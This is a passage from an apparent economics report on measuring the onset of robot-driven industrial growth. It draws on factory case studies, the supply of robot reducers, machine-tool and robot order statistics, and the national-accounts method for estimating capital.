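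A threshold based on the work machines actually do is more likely to be reached after fast growth begins. Suppose people do half of all factory work, measured by the hours people once needed for each unit of output. If the workforce stays the same size and workers can move to whatever tasks remain, output can double only if the human hours in each unit halve. If output doubles every year, the human share falls from 50 to 10 per cent in 2.3 years, so machines reach 90 per cent more than two years after fast growth begins. Publication would take up to three more years if the figures came out as slowly as the Census Bureau's.

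Like the test based on human hours per robot, this threshold needs a time limit, because even if output grew by only 3 per cent a year, the machines' share would reach 90 per cent after 54 years. A rule could use the time the share takes to rise from 50 to 90 per cent, if statisticians used the same list of products and tasks throughout.

Full automation would be a worse threshold than 90 per cent, because the last human tasks may never disappear. A firm might keep one person because the law requires it, or because that person notices odd faults and costs very little. Self-driving cars still have remote staff who can step in. The answer to a question about when an industry will be "fully automated" may then depend on when the last employee leaves, which could be decades after the need for human labour stopped limiting growth.

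Counting human hours per unit of output avoids this problem. Suppose the pump factory automates everything except the job of one caretaker, who works 40 hours a week. At 1,000 pumps a week, each pump takes 2.4 minutes of human work. If the factory expands to 100,000 pumps a week with the same caretaker, each takes 1.4 seconds. Output has grown a hundredfold without any extra labour, while the machines' share of the work has risen only from 96 to 99.96 per cent.

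The count has to include suppliers' hours, as it does for the hours behind a robot. If the original pump factory hired an outside company to program and repair its machines, its own hours would fall from 400 to 300 a week, even though people would still be doing the same work.

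## Factory cases: what lights-out production has amounted to

Some real factories resemble the pump factory with a single caretaker. For more than 40 years, companies and journalists have described factories that run with almost nobody on the production line. The best-known ones make robots, shavers and phones. The reported number of people in such a plant depends heavily on who is counting, and published output figures often show what the plant could make at full capacity rather than what it made.

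### Robots that build robots

FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine tools, has its main factories near Mount Fuji. In IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025), the computer scientist Toby Walsh writes that FANUC has run a "dark factory" there since 2001, where robots assemble other robots day and night without lights, heat or human supervision.

Other accounts give earlier dates and more people. According to Freitas and Merkle, FANUC opened a $38 million "unmanned" robot factory in the area in January 1981. It ran with nobody present for one or two shifts out of three, and FANUC expected to need 100 supervisory staff. The company planned to increase yearly output from $70 million to $300 million within five years with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual number. But the plant failed commercially and FANUC eventually shut it. In April 1998 the company opened a new version, where a two-armed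 robot assembled smaller robots from finished parts. Dating the start of robot-driven growth to the first factory where robots build robots could therefore give 1981, 1998 or 2001.

FANUC's factories still have people in them. Tilley, of the consulting firm McKinsey, puts the staff of one robot-making plant at four workers per shift. Shinichi Tanzawa, head of FANUC Europe, said in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021) that some of the company's factories have only a handful of people. Most of the staff are engineers, who get an alarm on their phones when something goes wrong.

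Machining runs unattended for longer than any other stage. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* describes machining plants that can run without people at night and over weekends, and a news report carried by Plastech says one tool plant can run mostly unattended for 700 hours a month. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant, opened in 2018, where automatic carts link every step and a conveyor takes finished parts to the robot factory next door. Assembly still relies partly on people. Robots assemble the tool changers for FANUC's drilling machines, but people work beside robots to assemble the spindles and the heavy parts of its moulding and wire-cutting machines.

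FANUC's engineers took a long time to get people off the factory floor, even for simple products. In 2000 the company began to automate production of metal cabinets for robot controllers, which FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* calls its first attempt at full automation. That suggests the "unmanned" plant of 1981 was less automated than its name implied. The first cabinet line handled parts inefficiently and kept stopping for minor faults. Engineers changed the layout for a second building in 2011, made the equipment more compact for a third in 2016, and renewed the first in 2022. After 22 years, their goal was still to run for long hours "with minimal staff".

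FANUC is also the best evidence that robots building robots need not lead to fast growth. Tanzawa said that the company used more than 4,000 robots in its own factories. According to the IFR's *FANUC produces 750000th robot*, it was making about 8,000 robots a month when it reached that total, so every two weeks it made about as many robots as it used itself. If a robot factory needed only robots, FANUC could have doubled its factories every two weeks. But it had no need for more factories, because the ones it had could make 11,000 robots a month and more than a quarter of that capacity was idle. Customer orders were probably the limit.

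### Shavers and phones

In 2012 the Philips shaver factory at Drachten, in the Netherlands, had 128 robot arms. They bent connector wires and slipped them into tiny holes, so fast that Philips put the arms in glass cages to protect the people supervising them. *Skilled work, without the worker* (Markoff, 2012) reported several dozen workers on each of three daily shifts, about a tenth as many as at a Philips plant in China that assembled shavers by hand.

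Tilley counts only nine production workers at Drachten. Industrial Automation India's *A Future-Proof Assembly Concept for High-End Razors* reports that the plant's 1,500 employees make close to eight million shavers a year. The three counts may come from different years, or they could all be right for the same year, if one covers the line, another the hall and another the whole site, where Philips also develops its new models. Yearly output per person is almost 900,000 shavers on the narrowest count and about 5,300 on the widest. The Chinese plant made 20 million simpler shavers a year, so most Philips shavers still came from the factory with more people.

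Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, opened a phone factory in Beijing in February 2024. Zhakiyanova (2026), a journalist who visited the factory, reports in *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory* that about 220 workers on a 310-metre production line inspect phones and step in when something goes wrong. Others load components into machines and move finished phones to the packaging equipment, according to Duc (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*. Schmidt, in *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, also saw people cleaning camera lenses under a microscope. These accounts contradict BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People*, which describes the factory as having no human workers on site.

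Xiaomi says that 81 per cent of production is automated, but that figure means little without a list of what it covers. The staff numbers are more useful. Schmidt reports that a conventional line needs around 450 people to make 300 phones an hour, while Xiaomi's needs 220 to make 600. If all these people work at the same time, the human labour in each phone falls from 90 minutes to 22. This fourfold gain is smaller than the sixfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar think AI could achieve by directing human workers. The calculation also leaves out everyone who makes the chips, screens and batteries.

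The output figures are inconsistent. Zhakiyanova writes that the factory makes about 600 phones an hour and more than 10 million a year, but at 600 an hour, a factory that never stopped would make only 5.3 million a year. Duc says that the factory has 11 lines and could make 10 million phones a year at full capacity. If each line made 600 phones an hour, the factory could make 58 million a year. The 600 may refer to one line, and the others may be slower or do different work. Nobody could calculate a growth rate from these numbers.

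### Two retreats

In the 1980s, General Motors tried to overtake its Japanese rivals by automating. According to the Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, its spending on new technology and automation rose from $6 billion in 1983 to $10 billion in 1985, a rate that doubles spending in under three years. Yet in 1986 GM made only 11.7 cars per employee, compared with 16.1 at Ford and 57.7 at Toyota. Part of the gap may reflect how much each company bought from suppliers, since GM made over two thirds of its own parts. But comparisons between individual plants also suggest that automation did not make GM more productive. The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reports that GM's most productive American factory was a fairly low-tech plant it ran with Toyota in California. Two of its newest and most automated plants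 had more workers and lower productivity than many older factories belonging to its American competitors.

At GM's Hamtramck plant in Detroit, robots smashed cars and tore each other apart, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Results*. The monitoring computers produced more data than the staff had time to read. Robert Lutz, a senior executive at several American carmakers, told the Tuck School of Business that GM had removed workers from the line and then had to hire technicians who cost more.

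GM also had a showcase, the Vanguard axle plant in Saginaw, Michigan. The University of Texas at Austin's *GM's Plants*, citing a 1988 article, reports that the plant had $52 million of equipment and only 42 workers over two shifts. But *‘Learning laboratory’ aims to perfect automation concepts* (Kochan, 1988) found that only the machining area was fully working. Engineers had barely begun to commission the assembly area, and the automated system for gathering parts into kits did not exist yet. The low staff number was therefore for a mostly unfinished factory.

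Tesla's retreat from automation was narrower. In its letter to shareholders for the first quarter of 2018, Tesla (2018) admitted adding "too much automation too quickly" to the production of its Model 3 car. It went back to manual or partly automated work on portions of the battery module line, part of the materials-handling system, and two steps of final assembly. Tesla said that automation had worked well in most of the rest, including body welding, and that it meant to automate the remaining steps later. Those few steps still held back the whole factory, which made 2,270 cars in its best week that April, against a target of 5,000. Elon Musk, the chief executive, said that humans were underrated, as Korosec (2018) reported in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*.

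### The humanoid factories of 2026

In April 2026 two Chinese companies, Leju Robotics and Dongfang Precision, opened a factory that can make 10,000 humanoid robots a year. According to Reid (2026), in *China’s new factory is producing one humanoid robot every 30 minutes*, each robot goes through 24 stages and 77 checks. At one robot every half hour, 10,000 robots would take 5,000 hours, or about 14 hours a day, so the line would stand idle for two fifths of the year at its rated output. The 10,000 figure is only a capacity, and it is larger than the IFR's count of full-size humanoids for the whole world in 2025. Reid doesn't report how many robots the plant has made, how many people work there, or what share of the assembly robots do.

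Figure, an American humanoid robot company, announced a factory called BotQ in March 2025. It said the first production line could make up to 12,000 robots a year and that it intended to use its own humanoids to help build others. This plan is directly relevant to whether robot-driven growth has begun, but it doesn't show how much of the work the robots actually do.

Tesla has gone furthest in giving up existing production. *«Конец эпохи»* (Dexter, 2026) reported in July that the company had torn out its Model S and Model X assembly line at Fremont, California, to make room for its Optimus humanoid. In September, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) put output at several hundred robots a week and described hands that broke and suppliers that could not keep up. Even 500 a week would be 26,000 a year, under 3 per cent of the million a year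 that Tesla has talked about.

It is unclear when production began. Tesla's 21 October update announced the start of production at Fremont and called it an "Early Ramp", according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026), but a month earlier Lambert had reported that Tesla was making hundreds of robots a week. Those robots may have come from a pilot line, since the October announcement concerned high-volume lines. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that shipments to customers could begin in 2027, and *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) gives late 2027 as the target.

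These factories show that companies expect to sell many humanoids. They are poor evidence that robots can build robots, because a fast assembly line can have people at every stage, as car factories did for most of the twentieth century.

### Why an unattended factory still needs people

A factory can run unattended and still be far from closure, because people may do their work at other times or in other places. Freitas and Merkle describe a machine shop in Leicester, England, where an operator set up the machines at six in the evening, checked them at nine and left them to run until seven the next morning. Haas Automation, a Californian machine-tool maker, ran its machine shop for two shifts, the second almost without people, but assembled the machines in a single staffed shift. At an IBM keyboard factory in Texas, nobody handled the product, but engineers and technicians stayed on site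 to look after the machines.

A factory with no workers on the line still depends on people for four kinds of work. They make the parts and materials it buys, and they maintain and repair its machines. They also reset and reprogram the line for a new product. Xiaomi has cut this changeover from a week to ten hours for a new phone model, according to Schmidt. Finally, people design and build the factory itself, as FANUC's engineers did four times to make cabinets.

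Suppose a factory makes electric motors for machine tools, and its owners automate the whole line. The table shows invented figures for all the human hours that go into each motor.

| Where people work | Hours per motor before | Hours per motor after |
|---|---|---|
| On the production line | 2.0 | 0 |
| Making bought parts and materials | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Maintenance and repair | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Changeovers and programming | 0.2 | 0.4 |
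| Building the plant and its machines | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Total | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The line has no workers, but each motor still takes 86 per cent as much labour as before, counting both the factory and its suppliers. The same total number of people could therefore make only 17 per cent more motors. In this example, automation doubles the hours spent on maintenance, changeovers and construction because the line has more machines and they are more complicated. GM's experience with technicians suggests that such increases are realistic.

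Running at night helps somewhat. If the unstaffed line made three times as many motors with the same building and machines, the hour spent on construction would fall to 20 minutes per motor and the total to about 5.3 hours, still three quarters of the original figure. The four hours in bought parts would fall only if the suppliers automated too.

### A register of unattended production

No statistical office is known to count the output of lights-out factories. Answers to the US Census Bureau's questions about factory robots do not show whether anyone was in the building. Official statistics group factories by product, so a phone from Xiaomi's line goes into the same total as one assembled by hand. A factory may also run lights-out only on its night shift, and it reports both shifts together.

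A statistical office could fill this gap with a register that collected three figures from each plant every year. The first is the number of hours the plant ran with no production workers present, and what it made in them. FANUC's tool plant shows why hours alone would not be enough. A 30-day month has only 720 hours, and *Direct input and output system* describes a FANUC production system designed to run unattended for all of them. A plant that already runs unattended for 700 hours a month has almost no room to improve, so the register would have to add up output across many plants instead of looking for a record number of hours.

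The second figure is people per unit of output. The count of people should include technicians, contractors and set-up crews on all shifts. The rule for whom to count should be fixed, because the Drachten plant can be said to have nine, several dozen or 1,500 people depending on who is included. Output should be the number of products that left the plant, with capacity listed in a separate column.

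The third is the share of output that is production equipment rather than consumer goods.

| Plant | Unattended running | People per unit of output | Production equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC | Nights and weekends in machining | No figure | Nearly all output |
| Philips, Drachten | No, staff on every shift | One per 5,300 to 900,000 shavers a year | None |
| Xiaomi, Beijing | No, about 220 people on a line | 22 minutes per phone | None |
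| Leju and Dongfang | No figure | No figure | Depends on who buys the humanoids |

None of these plants has all three figures, and FANUC, which matters most for the question, lacks the second. The register could start with makers of production equipment, which would keep it small. But it would then leave out the hours of suppliers who make no equipment, so it would not measure closure. Statisticians would have to combine it with the input-output tables, or extend it to the main suppliers, before they could apply the test of an eightfold rise in output without extra human hours.

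### What a new case report is worth

Case reports appear sooner than statistics. A journalist can visit a factory the week it opens, while the Census Bureau's robot figures can take almost three years to appear. But so far, case reports have raised false alarms. FANUC's first robot factory closed, GM's automated plants were less productive than ordinary ones, and Markoff wrote of Drachten in 2012 that "This is the future." Markoff also reported in the same article that the electronics maker Foxconn planned to install more than a million robots within a few years, which is more than the whole world installed in 2025.

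The errors mostly overstate automation because companies choose what to show. They invite the press to openings, quote capacities and seldom announce that they have put people back on the line. Tanzawa says that FANUC automates its own factories partly to prove what its products can do, so it may automate more than would be profitable for other companies.

Suppose a striking report of a factory without people appears in half of all ordinary years and is certain to appear in the year robot-driven growth begins. Such a report could at most double the odds that this growth has begun, so someone who put the chance at 2 per cent before reading it should put it at about 4 per cent afterwards.

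Case reports can also miss what companies keep secret. Michelin, the French tyre maker, opened a highly automated plant in 1994 with only 50 workers and refused to reveal its capacity, according to Freitas and Merkle. A company or government with a lead in self-expanding industry would have even more reason for secrecy.

It would be more telling if a machine-tool maker opened several identical plants, each needing fewer people to build, set up and run than the one before, while its suppliers hired nobody. That would be early evidence of robot-driven industrial growth. FANUC has come closest, with three cabinet buildings in 16 years, but its engineers redesigned the second and third instead of copying the first.

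## Component supply and orders: what moves before robots are built

A robot factory can't expand unless its suppliers do, so the suppliers' order books could show a build-up months before robot counts do. But orders have misled people before. Orders for Japanese machine tools, which cut and grind metal parts for other machines, have soared and slumped twice in the past ten years, and were soaring again in the autumn of 2026.

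### From ore to a moving joint

A robot starts as iron ore, copper, bauxite and rare-earth minerals. Refiners turn these into steel, wire, aluminium and magnet alloys. Component makers cut and grind the steel into gears, screws and bearings, and robot makers combine a motor, a gearbox and sensors into each joint.

The motor is usually a servo motor, which a controller can hold at an exact speed or position. Its rare-earth magnets are strong for their weight, and China makes most of the world's supply of these magnets. An encoder measures the joint's angle, and a torque sensor measures its turning force. Where a limb needs a straight push, a planetary roller screw converts the motor's rotation into straight-line motion, using small threaded rollers around a threaded shaft.

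Motors spin fast but with little force, so most joints also need a reducer. In a planetary reducer, small gears circle a central gear inside a toothed ring. In a cycloidal reducer, a lobed disc wobbles inside a ring of pins and rotates by one lobe for each turn of the motor. A strain wave reducer has a thin, flexible toothed cup inside a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. The motor turns an oval plug inside the cup, which presses the cup's teeth into the ring's. If the cup has 100 teeth and the ring has 102, the cup shifts by two teeth with each turn of the motor. The motor therefore turns 50 times to turn the joint once, and the joint gets 50 times the motor's torque, minus losses to friction.

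| Part | Where a humanoid uses it | Some of the makers | Humanoids a year that world supply allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducer | Thighs and other loaded joints | Wittenstein (Germany), Harmonic Drive Systems (Japan) | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducer | Elbows | Nabtesco, Sumitomo (Japan) | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducer | Wrists and fingers | Harmonic Drive Systems, Leaderdrive (China) | 1 million |
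| Torque sensor | Joints | ATI (United States) | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoder | Joints | Heidenhain (Germany), Renishaw (Britain) | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screw | Limbs that push in a line | Schaeffler (Germany), Rollvis (Switzerland) | 1.5 million |
| Servo motor | Joints | Yaskawa (Japan), Inovance (China) | 4.5 million |

### Why reducers set the ceiling

The last column comes from Denain and Rivière, who divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number in one humanoid. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year and a humanoid uses six, so that is enough for 500,000 robots. They make about 2 million cycloidal reducers and a humanoid uses four, which gives the same number. There are enough cameras, bearings and batteries for at least ten times today's robot production.

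Half a million humanoids is about 30 times the number made in 2025. If production kept doubling every six months, it would reach this ceiling in two and a half years. The true ceiling is lower because humanoids would not get the entire supply. If each of the 602,000 industrial robots installed in 2025 used two cycloidal reducers, 800,000 would be left, enough for 200,000 humanoids. Longer waits for reducers would therefore be an early sign that humanoid production was becoming large.

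Denain and Rivière based their count on a fairly simple robot with 22 reducers. They warn that nimble hands, such as those of Tesla's Optimus, could raise the number threefold or more. The table recalculates the ceiling for a robot with three times as many joints in two ways. The first triples the number of every kind of reducer. The second adds only strain wave reducers, as would be likely if the new joints were all in the hands.

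| Design | Planetary | Cycloidal | Strain wave | Humanoids a year | Time to reach it, doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot | 6 | 4 | 12 | 500,000 | 2.5 years |
| Three times as many of each | 18 | 12 | 36 | 167,000 | 1.7 years |
| All extra joints in the hands | 6 | 4 | 56 | 214,000 | 1.9 years |

The last row may be too generous, since finger joints need much smaller reducers than existing production lines make. But Denain and Rivière point out that warehouse work and light manufacturing do not require full dexterity.

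Reducer makers can also expand. They work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and need no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with present plans. They consider a 10- to 30-fold rise plausible if demand jumps suddenly, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year, or 1.7 to 5 million if each robot used three times as many reducers.

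In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd gets a far higher number by converting car production to robots by weight. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each. If factories could turn half that weight into 80 kg robots, they could make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion and thinks possible in under five years. At 22 reducers each, 840 million robots would need over 18 billion reducers, about 1,100 times what the world makes now. One reader objected that the bottleneck is usually suppliers and their own suppliers, and rarely factories. The reducer figures support that objection, and weight is as misleading here as it was for the lunar factory.

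### Building times and sudden demand

A new factory takes months or years to build, even with unlimited money. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from ground-breaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière assume a best case of six to nine months for China, where 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or longer, though a company can convert an American car plant in six to ten months.

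Denain and Rivière estimated how fast production could then grow by looking at industries that faced a sudden rise in demand. Their table gives the factor by which yearly output multiplied before and after the shock. The last column converts the post-shock factor into a doubling time.

| Case | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
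| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the shock raised the yearly growth multiple by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. They infer doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for mature types. For robotic arms alone, which start from slower growth, the same calculation gives 10 to 20 months.

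The wartime cases also show that output can double quickly without robots. American tank output doubled every six months, faster than Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to multiply at first. This was two decades before the first industrial robot, and the work was done by people whom governments had moved from other industries. Humanoid production could also grow by drawing workers from other industries. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. If the factory staff each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would spend 8 to 24 hours on each robot, not counting work at suppliers. A rich country could find that many workers without automating anything.

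If demand jumped at the end of 2027, manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. Denain and Rivière think that by the end of 2030 manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Little of this would be visible in robot counts in 2028, but orders for machine tools and reducers should jump that year.

### The series and how soon they appear

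Most manufacturers have to buy machine tools before they can make anything, so investors treat orders for them as an early sign of factory spending. Japan's machine-tool trade association publishes a first estimate of orders each month, followed by a final figure. Final orders for August 2026 were 64.7 per cent higher than a year earlier (Utsunomiya, 2026, *〈工作機械受注〉夏枯れかき消し絶好調継続､8月は前年比164.7％で過去2位の1978億円､外需は過去最高を更新*). September's were up 60 per cent, at a record ¥223 billion (Tokuda, 2026, *＜5分でわかる工作機械トレンド＞9月は過去最高の受注額､｢年間2兆円達成｣に王手も浮上する｢AI過剰投資｣の懸念*). The estimate for October came out on 11 November (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Japan Machine Tool Orders Rise 42.5%*).

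The Japan Robot Association (JARA) reports its members' orders and shipments every quarter, most recently in *四半期統計（2026年7～9月期）* (2026). China publishes its robot output monthly, and Xinhua's *10月份我国工业机器人产量同比增长26%* (2026) reported the October figure on 16 November. A monthly monitor by the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing tracks trade using customs records. I-Connect007's *Robot Orders Hold Steady in Q1 2026* (2026) covers North American robot orders.

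| Series | How often | Delay | Change on a year earlier | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese machine-tool orders (value) | Monthly | 11 days | +42.5% (October 2026) | 2.0 years |
| Japanese robot orders (units) | Quarterly | 3 weeks | +36.1% (July–September 2026) | 2.2 years |
| Japanese robot shipments (units) | Quarterly | 3 weeks | +5.4% (July–September 2026) | 13 years |
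| Chinese robot output (units) | Monthly | 2 weeks | +26.0% (October 2026) | 3.0 years |
| Chinese robot exports (value) | Monthly | 6 weeks | +47.9% (November 2025) | 1.8 years |
| North American robot orders (units) | Quarterly | 6 weeks | −0.1% (January–March 2026) | None |

China's figures for robot output need careful reading. China made 537,689 industrial robots in the first half of 2026, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Industrial Production Operation in June 2026* (2026). At that pace it would make over a million in the full year, while the IFR expects only 655,000 installations worldwide, so the bureau must count many machines that the IFR leaves out. The bureau covers only firms with yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan, and it collects no report for January. Its growth figures can also be inconsistent. Output rose 29.1 per cent in the first nine months, according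 to Xinhua's *前三季度我国工业机器人产量同比增长29.1%* (2026). Wang (2026), in *10月份中国工业机器人产量同比增长26%*, gives growth of 26 per cent for October and 32.3 per cent for the first ten months, but the ten-month figure should lie between the other two. The bureau may have revised earlier months, or someone may have made a mistake.

Company accounts are closer to the bottleneck. Harmonic Drive Systems makes strain wave and planetary reducers, but it also sells to makers of chip equipment, according to Morningstar's *Harmonic Drive Systems Inc*. It reports about six weeks after each quarter, as with its *Consolidated Financial Results for the Nine Months Ended December 31, 2025* (2026). Quartr's *Harmonic Drive Systems (6324) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2025) puts its orders from April to September 2025 at ¥29.5 billion, up 14.3 per cent. Humanoid orders were about ¥1.3 billion from July to September, and the company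 expected ¥2.5 billion for the full year, according to Investing.com's *This Japanese stock is surging on positive outlook for humanoid robot orders* (2025). That would be about 4 per cent of the year's orders if the total continued at the same pace. Humanoid orders could therefore double with little effect on the total, so the separate humanoid figure is the one to follow.

Nabtesco's total orders can rise without any increase in demand for robot parts. Envalith, which summarises company accounts, reports that orders at Nabtesco's transport business rose 42.2 per cent in early 2026 because of defence spending and new ships. That business does not supply parts for robot joints. Leaderdrive, as a listed Chinese company, can take up to four months to publish its annual results.

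Trade in parts is harder to interpret than trade in robots. The international customs code for gears also covers ball screws and ordinary gearboxes, so customs data under that code do not distinguish robot reducers from parts for other machinery. Magnets are also used in cars and wind turbines. China's magnet exports fell sharply for some months in 2025 after the government began to require licences for several types, so the fall is not evidence of a change in demand for robots.

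### Two booms that faded

A rule might date the onset to when Japanese machine-tool orders first grow by at least 41 per cent a year, fast enough to double within two years. This rule would have given two false alarms in the past decade.

In 2017 orders rose by about a third, and around the turn of the year monthly totals were more than 40 per cent higher than a year earlier. Orders reached a yearly record of ¥1.8 trillion in 2018, then fell by about a third in 2019. World robot installations, as counted by the IFR, peaked at just over 420,000 in 2018 and fell below 400,000 the next year.

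Orders jumped again by about 70 per cent in 2021, partly because the pandemic had depressed them in 2020. Robot makers had a record 2022, but by early 2023 their orders had fallen for two quarters in a row while production and shipments held steady, according to the trade magazine Seisanzai Japan. Machine-tool orders fell 14.8 per cent in the year to March 2024. Japanese robot shipments rose in early 2025 for the first time in two years. The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* (2026) reports that robot installations worldwide surged during the pandemic and then levelled off.

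Robot orders gave early warning of both turns. They began to fall in late 2022, about two quarters before shipments did, and began to rise again in the third quarter of 2024, also two quarters before shipments. Order figures also come out much sooner than the IFR's count. JARA released its figures for the first quarter of 2026 on 23 April, according to Seisanzai Japan's *Japan's industrial robot orders and production value hit record highs* (2026), while the IFR's count for 2026 is not due until September 2027.

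The rule now gives a third alarm. Robot orders also meet its threshold if measured by value, which rose 46.6 per cent in the latest quarter. The industry did not foresee this increase. In January JARA expected orders worth ¥1.03 trillion for 2026, and by June it had raised its forecast to ¥1.22 trillion (M Report, *JARA Forecasts Industrial Robot Orders to Reach Record ¥1.22 Trillion in 2026*, 2026). Its members had already taken orders worth ¥933 billion by the end of September, so even the new forecast looks low.

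The mix of buyers suggests a boom in AI hardware rather than machines making more machines. Tokuda reports that demand has moved from cars to data centres, chip-making equipment, aircraft, ships and energy, and that people in the industry worry about overinvestment in AI. Exports of machines that place components on circuit boards account for nearly two thirds of the rise in the value of JARA members' shipments. The IFR excludes those machines, so its count will miss much of this surge.

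Other kinds of investment are steady. Japan's core machinery orders, which exclude orders for ships and from power companies, fell 0.3 per cent from August to September, according to News On Japan's *Japan's Machinery Orders Fall for First Time in Two Months*. These figures take seven weeks to appear, but the 280 manufacturers in the wider survey also forecast their orders for the next quarter, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery Orders in March, 2026 and Forecast for Apr.-Jun. 2026* (2026).

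### How stockpiling magnifies swings

Orders swing more for suppliers further up the chain than for robot makers, because every firm adjusts its stocks as well as its production. Suppose each robot needs one set of reducers and one set of bearings. A robot maker sells 100 robots a month and keeps three months' supply of reducers, and the reducer maker keeps three months' supply of bearings. Robot sales then rise to 110 a month and stay there.

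| Month | Robots sold | Reducer sets ordered | Bearing sets ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 140 | 260 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 20 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

In month 2 the robot maker needs 110 sets of reducers for production and 30 more to raise its stock from 300 to 330. The reducer maker sees orders rise by 40 per cent and assumes they will stay that high, so it buys 140 sets of bearings for production and 120 for stock. A month later it has too many bearings and almost stops buying them. The bearing maker goes through a boom and a slump even though robot sales never fall.

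Shortages make orders a less reliable measure of demand. If deliveries take six months instead of three, buyers have to order three months earlier, and some order from two suppliers, then cancel one order. Tokuda reports that part shortages are already lengthening delivery times for machine tools. JARA's members took orders for 67,003 robots in the latest quarter and shipped 50,403. The gap could reflect lasting demand or customers securing a place in the queue, and it's impossible to tell which from the order figures.

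Machine-tool orders swing for another reason. Suppose a factory has 100 machines and replaces ten a year. To produce 10 per cent more, it has to buy another ten, which doubles its orders that year. The next year, its orders fall back to about 11. Growth in machine-tool orders is therefore weak evidence of a sustained expansion unless it lasts several years.

### Patterns that an ordinary boom would not produce

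Robot-driven growth would need more of everything that goes into factories, so the capacity to make many different parts should expand at the same time. This has not happened in China. The National Bureau of Statistics reported these changes in output for the first half of 2026.

| Product | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Industrial robots | +28.0% |
| Integrated circuits | +23.1% |
| Metal-cutting machine tools (units) | +6.9% |
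| Power generation equipment | +5.2% |
| Crude steel | −3.0% |
| Cement | −8.0% |

Robot output is growing fast in an economy that is making less steel and cement. Cement output fell by 8 per cent, which would be unlikely if robots were building factories on a large scale. An earlier sign than cement would be new plants for reducers, encoders, roller screws, magnets and machine tools, with all of these industries expanding together. Even that could be a false alarm, because orders for almost everything also rose in the 2021 recovery. The evidence would be stronger if the expansion continued after delivery times returned to normal, when firms no longer had a reason to stockpile.

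Purchases by the machine-tool makers themselves would be harder to confuse with a boom in data centres. Suppose these makers own N machine tools, each of which lets them build a new ones a year, so their output is aN. If a fraction δ of their machines wears out each year and their output grows at rate g, they must keep (g + δ)N machines for themselves. The share of output that stays in the industry is then

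(g + δ)/a

If a is 10 and δ is 7 per cent, the share is 1 per cent when output grows by 3 per cent a year, about 5 per cent when output doubles every two years, and 11 per cent when it doubles every year. A surge in outside orders would not raise the share unless the makers expanded their own plants, which they may hesitate to do after two slumps in ten years.

JARA publishes something close to this. From July to September 2026, its members shipped 207 robots to Japanese makers of metalworking machinery, up from 131 a year earlier. That was 2.3 per cent of domestic shipments, and a single new plant could explain the increase. Annual shipments to these makers fell from 645 in 2024 to 571 in 2025, according to JARA's *Shipments of Manipulators and Robots by Industries*. The series omits exports, which are four fifths of shipments, and may omit robots that a company such as FANUC builds for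 its own factories.

Human workers could also raise this share, so the test needs employment figures from the same firms. The Economist describes a Siemens factory in Amberg, Germany, that makes machine controllers. It produces about 20 times as much as it did in 1989 with roughly the same number of workers. The factory meets both conditions, since it makes production equipment and has grown without extra staff. But at that pace output takes about 25 years to rise eightfold, and the figures leave out workers at Siemens's suppliers.

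## National accounts: capital, output and the delay before a break shows

National accounts, the official statistics of what a country produces, earns and invests, cover all of industry, while orders for robots and machine tools cover only a small part. Robot-driven growth would eventually appear in the accounts whatever form the machines took, but it could go on for several years before anyone could tell it from an ordinary good year.

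### How statisticians estimate capital

Nobody counts all of a country's machines and buildings. Statisticians add up what firms have invested over the years and subtract what they think has worn out or gone for scrap. This is the perpetual inventory method, the most widely used approach according to the OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for statistical offices. In its simplest form,

K(t) = (1 − δ)·K(t−1) + I(t)

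where K(t) is the stock at the end of year t, I(t) is that year's investment after adjusting for inflation, and δ is, as before, the share of capital that wears out in a year. The IFR's 12-year rule for robots is a cruder version of the same method.

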